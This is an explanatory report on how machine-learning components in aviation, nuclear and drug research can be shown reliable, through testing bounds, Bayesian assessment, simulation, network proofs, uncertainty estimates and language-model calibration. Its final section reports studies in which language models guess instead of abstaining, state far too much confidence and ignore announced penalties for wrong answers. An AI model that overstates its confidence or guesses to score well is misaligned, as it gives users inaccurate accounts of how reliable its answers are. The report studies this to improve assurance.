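EASA is more optimistic. It proposes measuring a model's error and adding a margin for new data. This approach depends on a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse the model is likely to perform on new cases from the same source. EASA allows developers to derive the bound from the model's complexity or from a separate set of data.

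The simplest bound based on complexity counts the different models that training could have produced. If there are M possible models and n training examples, then with confidence C the margin is at most

√[(ln M + ln(1 / (1 − C))) / 2n]

EUROCONTROL's climb-rate network has about half a million adjustable numbers. If each is stored in 32 bits, ln M is about 11 million. With 10 million training examples, the bound applied to the error rate would be 74 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. Reducing it to one percentage point would take 55 billion examples. More refined bounds can be much tighter, but they would have to be enormously tighter than this one to support a limit of 1 in 10 million.

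M drops out of the formula when the test data are separate, because the developers have already chosen the model. For 46,000 tests at 99% confidence, the formula then gives a margin of 0.7 percentage points. If the model made no errors in those tests, the exact calculation from the start of this section limits the error rate to 0.01%, which is 70 times tighter. That calculation therefore gives the best bound available in this case, and it still requires just as many tests.

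EASA's method can work for failures with minor effects, where the limit might be 1 in 1,000. For stricter limits, EASA expects the margin may be too large. Developers would then have to constrain the training or change the surrounding system. The bound also holds only for new cases from the same source as the data, so it does not address the nuclear regulators' concern about drift.

### Using what engineers already believe

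Engineers usually have some opinion about a system before they test it. They may know that its design is simple or that similar products have worked well. Bayesian inference can combine such beliefs with test results, but the answer may depend on details of the beliefs that nobody can justify. With conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only a partial belief and assume the worst about the rest. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes an early version for claims by a single expert.

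Suppose engineers are 90% confident before testing that a protection system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. They have no view on the other 10%. A regulator wants 99% confidence that it fails at most once in 10,000. In the worst case, the system has a 90% chance of failing exactly once in 100,000 demands and a 10% chance of failing just over once in 10,000, since a system only slightly over the limit is the hardest kind of bad system to catch. After n demands without a failure, the odds that the system is good enough are

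(0.9 / 0.1) × e^(n × (0.0001 − 0.00001))

A confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, so the exponential has to reach 11. This takes about 26,600 demands.

| Confidence before testing | Demands needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 51,100 |
| 90% | 26,600 |
| 95% | 18,300 |
| 99% | 0 |

The first row exceeds the 46,000 in the standard calculation because the two results mean different things. The standard calculation shows that a bad system would rarely pass the test. The Bayesian one gives the probability that the tested system is good enough, which also depends on how likely it was to be bad before the test.

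A strong prior belief greatly reduces the testing needed, but somebody has to justify it. Under the formula that bases this belief on a developer's track record, 90% confidence would require eight earlier products that had all met the limit of 1 in 100,000. Even a strong prior doesn't make the aviation limit practical to test. Engineers who were already 90% confident of a failure rate of one in 10 billion hours would still need about 2.7 billion hours of testing to claim one in a billion with 99% confidence.

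*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the worst-case result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as assessors specify more of their beliefs. Assessors can therefore make the result less pessimistic by finding better evidence.

They should also question whether the tests are independent. Ten forecasts in one minute for the same climbing aircraft are nearly the same test. If 46,000 forecasts come in groups of ten like this, they count as only about 4,600 tests and support a limit of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

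*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that when the prior evidence is weak, a cautious assessor's confidence can eventually fall as successful tests accumulate. A very long run without failures may be a sign that failures come in bursts and that the tests all took place between bursts.

Operating records may be too vague to show how reliable a model is. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor for driverless cars. The monitor's log might show that it failed four times in 50,000 decisions, but not how many of those failures were misses. Salako and Muhammad show that even deliberately cautious use of such a log can make the monitor look safer than it is.

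It can also be hard to tell what counts as a failure. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, investigators have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking. The same problem arises when air traffic controllers turn an aircraft to avoid a predicted conflict. In a shadow trial, researchers would have to reconstruct what would have happened whenever a controller intervened before the AI's forecast could be checked.

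### Simulation and gradual deployment

A reactor protection system might face one real demand a year, so observing 46,000 would take 46,000 years. If a simulator can run a demand in a tenth of a second, the same test takes 77 minutes. Butler and Finelli recognised this exception for systems that act rarely and are quick to test. They thought it would seldom help with real-time systems such as flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second.

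Computers have become much faster and cheaper since then. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini noted that the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail less than once in a billion demands. At a tenth of a second each, 4.6 billion simulated demands would take 1,000 computers about five days. The main doubts would then be whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. If engineers are only 95% sure that the simulator includes the conditions that make the system fail, more runs will not remove the remaining 5% doubt.

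Testers can save more time by concentrating on dangerous cases. Suppose 1 in 10,000 aircraft encounters is dangerous and a model must fail in at most 1 in 10 million encounters overall. If the model can fail only in dangerous encounters, testers only need to show that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 of them, which takes 4,600 tests instead of 46 million.

This shortcut assumes that the estimate of how common dangerous encounters are is correct, and that the model is safe in ordinary encounters. If dangerous encounters are ten times as common as estimated, the overall failure rate could be ten times the limit. Proving by random testing that the model is safe in ordinary encounters would again take 46 million tests. This second assumption is harder to defend for a learned model than for a conventional program, because a learned model may fail on a case that looks easy to a person.

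Gradual deployment collects evidence from real use while limiting the harm. Salako and Muhammad describe a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which each period of safe operation justifies a further period of limited length. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run 1,000 hours without a failure has a 95% chance of running about 53 more without one. After 10,000 hours, the next stage could last about 530 hours with the same chance of no failure.

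The method suits a pump monitor or a traffic-planning tool, because the operator could tolerate an early failure and would learn from it. It is a poor way to approve a system whose first failure could kill hundreds of people. Under the same assumption of no prior opinion about reliability, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only a one in a million chance of reaching a billion hours without one.

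Salako and Muhammad also point to methods that apply evidence from an old version of a system to a new one, provided that assessors can justify assuming the change was an improvement. This assumption is hard to justify for a retrained network, which may do better on average but worse on a rare aircraft type.

### Proving what a network will do

A proof can cover every input in a range, including those nobody would think to test. Many neural networks consist of units whose output is zero below a certain input and rises in a straight line above it. Once a solver has fixed which units are on and which are off, it can do the rest of the proof with ordinary algebra.

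Suppose a tiny network has one input, x, between 0 and 1. One unit outputs x. Another outputs zero until x reaches 0.5 and x − 0.5 after that. The network subtracts the second unit's output from the first's, and engineers want to prove that the result never exceeds 0.6. Bounding each unit separately shows only that the first outputs at most 1 and the second at least 0, so the result could be as high as 1. The solver therefore splits the range of x at 0.5. Below that point, the result is x, which is at most 0.5. Above it, the result is x − (x − 0.5), which is always 0.5. This proves that the result never exceeds 0.6 for any possible input, which no amount of testing could do.

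The number of splits makes this difficult. The best-known early example involves ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. Researchers had trained 45 small networks to replace its large table of instructions. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and 300 units, which allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver that could rule out most combinations without checking them one by one. They proved, for example, that most of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. They also found inputs for which some networks broke other rules.

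The National Academies reported progress in verifying networks in 2025 but still called for critical research on applying the methods to larger ones. Another obstacle is specifying what to prove. ACAS Xu receives distances and angles, so engineers can write "straight ahead and approaching" as a formula, but nobody has a formula for what a cracked weld looks like in a photograph. As the National Academies explain, a learned component's specification is its set of training examples, so there may be no complete rule to prove.

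Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that even a correct proof applies only to a formal description of a product and its surroundings. If a sensor gives the wrong distance, a network can satisfy every proved rule and still produce bad advice. Proofs are therefore most useful for small networks with a few measured inputs, including some that monitor pumps or estimate climb rates.

### What has changed since the National Academies' study?

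The National Academies concluded, based on knowledge up to the end of 2024, that machine-learning components do not yet meet safety-critical standards, because they rely on statistical assumptions that give too little weight to rare events and may not perform consistently in all operating conditions. They also said that existing machine-learning methods alone could not reduce an image classifier's error rate from 3% to one in a billion. They recommended redesigning components to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operational domain, and building systems that can tolerate the remaining errors.

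AI models have become far more capable since then. A better model is more likely to pass a long test, but the test has to be just as long. Even a model that never fails would need 4.6 billion hours to demonstrate a failure rate below one per billion hours by testing alone. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, argues that higher benchmark scores have not brought guarantees of performance. He proposes that the US government coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules. Engineers could inspect the rules and perhaps prove things about them, but they would still have to test any network that turns camera images or sensor readings into the facts the rules use.

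Testing can show that a fixed model with a narrow task meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, provided that engineers can demonstrate that the simulator is realistic. For a limit of one in a billion, they need a separate safeguard or a proof, because a feasible test could establish only a small part of the claim.

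## How do models estimate their own uncertainty, and how good are the estimates?

A long test gives one failure rate for all of a model's outputs, but some outputs are much more likely to be wrong than others. If a model could identify those outputs, people could check them and rely on the rest. Engineers have several ways to estimate the uncertainty of a single output, but each accounts for only some sources of error.

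### Probabilities straight from the model

A neural network that diagnoses faults calculates a score for each type of fault in its training data, then uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. These probabilities mostly reflect aleatory uncertainty, such as the uncertainty between two faults whose noisy readings overlap. If a pump develops a fault that was absent from training, the probabilities of the known faults must still add up to 100%, and one of them may be close to 100%.

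Even on familiar inputs, the probabilities are often wrong. *AeroCast* (2026), a paper on predicting the paths of airborne obstacles, cites a finding by Guo and colleagues that modern deep networks are systematically miscalibrated. The usual repair is temperature scaling, in which developers convert each probability to log-odds, divide by a number fitted on cases kept out of training, and convert back. Dividing by 2 turns a stated 95% into 81%, and 99% into 91%. For yes-or-no questions, this leaves the cases in the same order of confidence, so a model that abstains on its least confident 20% will still abstain on the same cases.

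### Ensembles and Gaussian processes

An ensemble is a group of models that developers train separately for the same task, usually from different random starting points. Where training data are plentiful, the members tend to agree. Where data are scarce, they fill the gap in different ways, so disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. If each member also predicts its own margin of error, then

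total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' predictions

The total variance of an ensemble's forecast is the average of the networks' variances, which is mostly aleatory, plus the variance of their mean forecasts, which is mostly epistemic. Suppose three networks forecast that an aircraft will take 480, 500 and 520 seconds to climb, each with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. The total standard deviation is about 26 seconds. If they forecast 400, 500 and 600 seconds for an unfamiliar aircraft type, with the same individual standard deviations, the total rises to about 84 seconds.

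Combining the networks' disagreement with their own variances seems to help. *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports one test in which stated uncertainty correlated with actual error at 0.41 for disagreement alone, 0.45 for the variances alone and 0.55 for both, although the results varied considerably between runs. However, networks trained on the same data can all agree on a wrong answer, much as identical protection channels can fail together.

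A Gaussian process makes its forecast from past cases and gives more weight to those most similar to the new one. Its uncertainty is small near past cases and grows to a fixed maximum far from them. With a single past flight and no measurement noise, the standard deviation is

σ × √(1 − r²)

where σ is the spread among flights in general and r is the similarity between the two flights, from 0 to 1. Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas (2026), in *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data with a Physics-Informed Machine Learning*, found a spread of 55.5 seconds in the time that Boeing 737-800s took to climb to 30,000 feet. A past flight with a similarity of 0.95 would cut that to about 17 seconds, while one with a similarity of 0.1 would leave it at 55.

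A Gaussian process therefore captures both kinds of uncertainty, but its designer has to choose the formula that measures how similar two cases are. If that formula has no term for ice on the wings, the model will treat an ice-covered aircraft like a clean one and may underestimate the uncertainty of its prediction.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector checks the model's input rather than its answer, so it captures only epistemic uncertainty. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the aviation company Daedalean, calls this check a prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on new data.

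Some detectors judge one input at a time, like the network that rebuilds pump readings and treats a large error as a warning, while others need a batch. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, measured the statistical distance between recent inputs and the training data. They prepared batches with known shares of corrupted traffic-sign images, compared the distance with the error rate in each, and fitted a curve that converts any new distance into an uncertainty between 0 and 1. In a simulated driving example, their method needed about 140 samples for a reliable result. Collecting that many radar returns from one aircraft, at one every six seconds, would take about 14 minutes.

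A model can be right about an unfamiliar input, and many errors happen on familiar ones. A detector of unfamiliar inputs is therefore useful alongside the other methods but a poor replacement for them.

### The conformal procedure

Conformal prediction can give any model a range with a stated chance of containing the right answer. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses it to set alerts with a chosen miss rate. An engineer who wanted 99% ranges for climb times would do the following:

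1. Train the model on past flights.
2. Take 999 other flights, the calibration cases, and calculate the model's error on each in seconds.
3. Sort the 999 errors from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply 1,000 (the number of calibration cases plus one) by 99%, which gives 990, and find the 990th smallest error. Suppose it is 70 seconds.
5. Give every new forecast a range of 70 seconds on either side.

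If the new flight resembles the calibration flights, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 990th smallest calibration error only if it is among the ten largest, which has a 1% chance. This holds for any model and any pattern of errors. A bad model gets wide ranges, and the ranges don't separate aleatory from epistemic uncertainty.

For a diagnosis, the procedure produces a set of possible answers instead of a range. A set with one answer is a confident prediction, and a set with several can count as an abstention.

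A 1% allowance requires at least 99 calibration cases. An allowance of 1 in 10 million, the limit in the air traffic example, would require at least 9,999,999 cases. The procedure therefore does not avoid the long tests that very strict limits require.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 99% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With a single set of 999 flights, the true miss rate has a 90% chance of lying between about 0.5% and 1.6%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a stricter version that limits the miss rate for the calibration set in use. To be 95% sure that the miss rate is at most 1%, the engineer would take the 995th smallest error instead of the 990th.

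The guarantee also averages over different kinds of case. Suppose 5% of pump readings come from a rare fault. If the sets contain the right answer for every other reading but for only 80% of the rare fault, overall coverage is still 99%:

0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 80% = 99%

*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) measured this effect on four sets of molecules, with a target of 90%. It also tried the standard remedy of calculating a separate threshold for each class.

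| Property to predict | Share of molecules in the rarer class | Coverage of that class with one threshold | With separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks a particular enzyme | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% |
| Enters the brain | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% |
| Triggers a cell's stress response | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% |
| Fails clinical trials because it is toxic | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% |

In the brain dataset, overall coverage was 90.2%, so a team that checked only that figure would have noticed nothing wrong.

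With separate thresholds, the average set for clinical toxicity grew from 0.99 answers to 1.75. Since there are only two possible answers, at least three-quarters of the sets must have contained both, so the model was abstaining on most molecules. Separate thresholds also require enough rare cases. That dataset had 112 toxic molecules, of which about 28 were available for calibration, so the smallest possible error allowance is about 3.4%.

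The guarantee does not hold if new cases differ from the calibration cases. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains a correction that gives more weight to types of calibration cases that have become more common. If fog made up 0.1% of the calibration flights but makes up 1% of flights at a new airport, each foggy calibration flight would count about ten times as much. The correction works only if the relationship between the model's inputs and the outcome has not changed, and it cannot account for fog if no calibration flight took place in fog.

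### Measuring the quality of an estimate

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. Testers group predictions by confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model makes 800 diagnoses with an average confidence of 95% and gets 92% of them right. It makes another 200 with a confidence of 70% and gets 55% right. The gaps are 3 and 15 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 15, or 5.4 points.

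Like good overall coverage, a low calibration error can hide poor coverage of a rarer class. Three of the models that Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov tried on the brain dataset had calibration errors of only 4 to 10 points, including the one that covered 64.8% of the rarer class.

A risk-coverage curve shows whether a model is less confident in the cases it gets wrong. Testers sort the cases by confidence, remove the least confident ones step by step, and plot the error rate among the rest. "Coverage" here means the share of cases the model answers, not the share of predicted ranges that contain the truth. The table shows a made-up model that gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong.

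| Share of cases answered | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| 80% | 40 of 800 | 5% |
| 60% | 15 of 600 | 2.5% |
| 40% | 6 of 400 | 1.5% |

Abstaining on the 200 least confident cases, 20% of the total, halves the error rate from 10% to 5% because those cases contain 60 of the 100 errors. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, they would contain about 20 errors, and the error rate would stay at 10%. Abstaining on 40% of cases still leaves six confident errors. Whether the extra abstentions are worthwhile depends on how much work a review takes compared with the harm an error does.

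### Molecules from new chemical families

Drug chemists often want predictions about molecules unlike any they have tested. In *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, Srivastava and Kassetty (2026) recreated this situation with 4,200 molecules and a model that predicts how readily each dissolves in fat. They tested the model on molecules whose core structure appeared nowhere else in the data, and used conformal prediction to produce ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

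Ranges calibrated on 441 molecules with familiar scaffolds contained the true value for only 84.1% of the test molecules. Calibrating on 428 molecules with other new scaffolds raised this to 90.4% and made the ranges about 15% wider. The model and the test molecules were the same, so the difference came from the calibration data. To get the better result, a laboratory must first measure several hundred of the new molecules. For a second property, entry into the brain, the share of ranges containing the true value stayed above its target with either calibration set.

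The estimates were also a weak guide to when the model should abstain. The ranges tended to be widest for molecules whose nearest relatives in the training data had very different measured values. A molecule's novelty affected the width less, although it was more closely related to the actual errors. Calibration could not correct this because it added the same amount to every range.

Using the uncertainty ranges to filter candidates slightly lowered the hit rate. Of the 124 molecules with the highest predictions, 61.5% were hits. When the researchers first discarded the 20% of molecules with the widest ranges, the hit rate among the top 124 that remained was 59.1%, or about three fewer hits. The molecules that replaced the discarded ones had lower predictions, and fewer of them were hits.

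*Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt, 2026) suggests that no single method is best for every drug property. The study compared eleven methods on 22 datasets about how the body handles drugs, and kept chemically similar molecules together when splitting the data. The method with the best average rank was an ensemble of neural networks that each made 30 predictions with some of their units randomly switched off. LightGBM, a simpler method based on decision trees, gave the best probabilities on more datasets than the ensemble did, but did badly on others.

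Fredsgaard and colleagues also checked how often a single split of the data gave the same top-ranked method as their full comparison. The two matched only 20% of the time for probabilities and 39% for ranges, so a company choosing a method from one such test would often choose the wrong one.

### Reactor faults that were absent from training

*Towards Open-Set Fault Diagnosis for Reactor Coolant Pumps under Unknown Fault Conditions* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways for a vibration-monitoring network to reject faults it had never seen. The network trained on 800 simulated samples of normal running and three faults, then was tested on 2,000 samples that also included three new faults. A repeat of the experiment used data from a bearing test rig. A result counted as correct if the network identified a known condition or rejected an unknown one.

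| Reason for rejecting an input | Accuracy, simulated pump | Accuracy, test rig |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability is too low | 76% | 80% |
| Network's internal signals are too far from those of known conditions | 92% | 97% |
| Networks trained on each known condition rebuild the signals badly, and softmax probability is low | 99.7% | 99.0% |

The softmax probability did worst in both experiments, as expected of a method that divides 100% among known conditions. The excellent results in the last row probably overstate how well the approach would handle an entirely new fault. The researchers had used oil whirl, an instability in the bearing's oil film, as an example of an unknown fault when they set the threshold, and two of the three new faults in the simulation combined oil whirl with an imbalance. The test rig is better evidence because its new fault, a rubbing shaft, was not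 used in the tuning.

Ordinary changes at a plant can make fault detectors less reliable, even when the fault is familiar. In *Robust Fault Detection with One-Class Training*, Ifeanyi and Coble used records from 69 sensors at the Hope Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey to detect debris blocking a pump's screen. They trained three detectors on healthy periods, and all three worked very well on other periods from the same year. But the plant's normal readings changed between 2014 and 2018. When they tried the 2014 detectors on 2018 data, one based on linear patterns did badly, and one that rebuilt the readings recognised most healthy periods but struggled to detect the blockages. The second failure is dangerous because operators would see few alarms and assume that all was well.

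The third detector measured how far each period was from the centre of the healthy ones. It separated every healthy period from every blocked one, but only after the researchers adjusted its threshold. An operator in 2018 would have needed examples from that year to set the threshold correctly. There were also only four blocked periods, and a detector that catches all four could still have a true miss rate as high as 53%, at 95% confidence.

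### Aircraft in bad weather and disrupted traffic

A storm or an unexpected turn makes an aircraft's path harder to predict, so a good model should give a wider range of landing times. In *Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction*, Kim, Yoon and Lee (2025) trained a network on arrivals at Incheon airport in South Korea to predict each aircraft's landing time and a standard deviation. The average error was 38 seconds, compared with 56 seconds for the best simpler method.

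In one cloudy scene, an aircraft had left its usual route, probably because a controller had steered it away from the clouds. The network's estimated uncertainty rose considerably, especially for aircraft farther from the airport. In an orderly scene in clear weather, it stayed very low. The estimates moved in the right direction, but this evidence comes from only two scenes. The researchers measured the accuracy of the predicted landing times, not how often the true time fell within the estimated range, so a standard deviation could have risen from 10 seconds to 60 when it should have risen to 180.

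The network also assumes that possible landing times follow a single bell curve. This doesn't fit when a controller might send an aircraft either ahead of another or behind it, because the landing time then has two likely values with a gap between them. *FlowATC* (2026) can represent such a choice because it generates many possible paths for the next two minutes.

Hodgkin and colleagues tested Gaussian processes and ensembles on climbs by ten aircraft types in the UK, using weather forecasts, the airline and other details as inputs. Their main score measures how close the whole range of predicted values is to what happened. For the Boeing 737-800, with about 30,000 flights, the ensemble's climb-time score was 35% better than that of a model that ignored the weather and the airline. For the Embraer 170, with 775 flights, it was 10% better. Both methods did worse than the simpler model at predicting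 the airspeed of the Pilatus PC-12, which had 360 flights.

Gaussian processes did better more often on the rarer aircraft types, and ensembles did better more often on the most common ones. Both methods did well on climb times for the King Air 200, which had only 318 flights, so a shortage of data was not always a problem. Each score is an average over all the test flights of one type, so a method could score well and still give ranges that are too narrow in a storm.

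*Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards* (2026) reports that about 70% of simulations predicted the real aircraft's performance without specific knowledge of the flight's environment. That would be about right if the predicted ranges were meant to cover one standard deviation either side, which should contain 68% of outcomes, but far too low if they were meant to contain 95%.

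*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* proposes a more demanding check for the UK airspace simulator. Developers would have to show, separately for each manoeuvre and aircraft type, that the spread of predicted paths matches the spread of real ones. Adding categories for storms and disrupted traffic would test the estimates when controllers most need them, though some combinations would have very few flights.

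Outcomes in service can also show that ranges have become too narrow, if the outcomes arrive quickly enough. For 200 forecasts with 90% ranges, about 20 outcomes should fall outside. If true coverage had dropped to 84%, as it did for the molecules with new scaffolds, about 32 would. If coverage were still 90%, a count that high would occur less than 1% of the time. A large airport can collect 200 landings in a day, although flights through the same storm tend to share errors and so provide less evidence than the same number of independent flights. Hope Creek had four blocked periods in the first five months of 2018, and at that rate collecting 200 would take about two decades.

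## Do language models know when they are likely to be wrong?

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes free text instead of giving a number or choosing from a fixed list. This makes its uncertainty harder to measure, because the same correct answer can be worded in many ways. It can also write as fluently about facts missing from its training data as about facts in it. Researchers call the resulting plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

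### Four ways to get a confidence level

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes an answer. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the chosen option can serve as the model's confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence this way on 1,000 factual questions with four options, after using another 1,000 to correct the probabilities by temperature scaling. The method works less well for free text, because different wordings of the same answer split the probability. If a model gives 40% to "300 °C" and 35% to "573 K", its confidence in that temperature is 75%, which is higher than either probability alone. Some companies also hide the probabilities from users.

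The simplest alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These stated levels were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence is also often far too high. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Gemini 3 Flash had an average confidence of 89% and a calibration error of 50 percentage points.

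A third method is to ask the same question several times and treat agreement as confidence. This can expose a random guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. But a model can also repeat a mistake. When they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so it gave the same wrong number at least five times.

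Developers can also train a model to state its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. One such rule deducts (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.24 points on average if it states 60%, and 0.36 if it states 95%. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a similar reward by averaging over the levels of risk that different users might accept. Software can then withhold any answer whose stated confidence is below the user's threshold. However, this training rewards accurate confidence only on the questions it includes, so a model trained on general knowledge may still be overconfident about reactor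 procedures.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns from a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

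Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the tests developers compete on discourage it. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for that answer. Under such scoring, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty.

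Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering pays when

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The next table shows what an answer with an 85% chance of being right would earn.

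| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 85% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 9 | −0.50 |
| 99% | 99 | −14.00 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but their formula gives 3.)

The target is how confident a model must be before it answers, so it should depend on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues concede that the penalty in a general test cannot match every user's real losses, but suggest that even a somewhat arbitrary target is useful if the instructions state it. A nuclear plant or a drug company can choose a better target because it has some idea of its own losses.

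### How often do leading models guess?

The company Artificial Analysis runs a test that penalises wrong answers. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. The models must answer from memory, without searching the web. They are told to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

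The test's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it declined. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 10 / 40, or 25%.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its test, with 3,000 questions, after removing those that had become too easy. The lowest guessing rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. (Effort is how much reasoning a model does before it answers.) Other models answer the most questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But a model can guess less without knowing less.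 On the older version, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a guessing rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which also answered more questions correctly.

A user, however, usually wants to know how likely a given answer is to be wrong, which also depends on how much the model knows. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores, with partly correct answers ignored.

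| Model | Questions answered correctly | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort), 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49 | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22 | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort), 2026 | 79% | about 57% | 12 | 13% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku declined to answer far more often than GPT-5, but a similar share of the answers it gave were wrong because it had much less knowledge. The hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.2 is an estimate based on its accuracy of 79% and its net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It has the highest net score of any model even though it seems to guess on more than half of the questions it cannot answer. A model that declined every question would be useless, but its hallucination rate would be zero.

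The wording of the instructions may also explain some of the gap between the lowest rate, 4%, and Claude Fable 5.2's rate of roughly 57%. With one point deducted for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence, but the instructions call only for a "confident" answer. Models may therefore apply different thresholds, such as 50% or 95%. Stating a confidence target, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would remove this ambiguity.

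### Do models respond when told the penalty?

Wang and colleagues told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made little difference.

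The researchers then applied the penalty rule to the models' answers themselves, discarding any answer whose stated confidence was too low. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam improved for all ten models. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to almost zero, and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. But every model still scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question, which scores exactly zero. Discarding answers this way corrects a model's failure to act on its stated confidence, but it cannot correct confidence that is too high.

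Kumaran and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with four models, including GPT-4o. When the models could abstain, confidence measured beforehand predicted which questions they would decline. In one of the models, Gemma 3, the researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that differed between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. They used only correct answers to find it, so that the pattern would not just reflect accuracy. Strengthening the pattern made the model abstain less, and reversing it made the model abstain more. This is good evidence that confidence has a causal effect on the decision to abstain.

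In a final experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence, and abstain if it was below a stated threshold. Changing the threshold changed how often the models abstained. The two studies may disagree because the models in the other study had to work out the threshold from a penalty. The questions also differed in difficulty. Kumaran and colleagues left out a fifth model that abstained only 4% of the time, so their results apply only to models that already abstained more often. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave differently. For now, it seems safer to have ordinary software, rather than the model, compare the confidence with the threshold.

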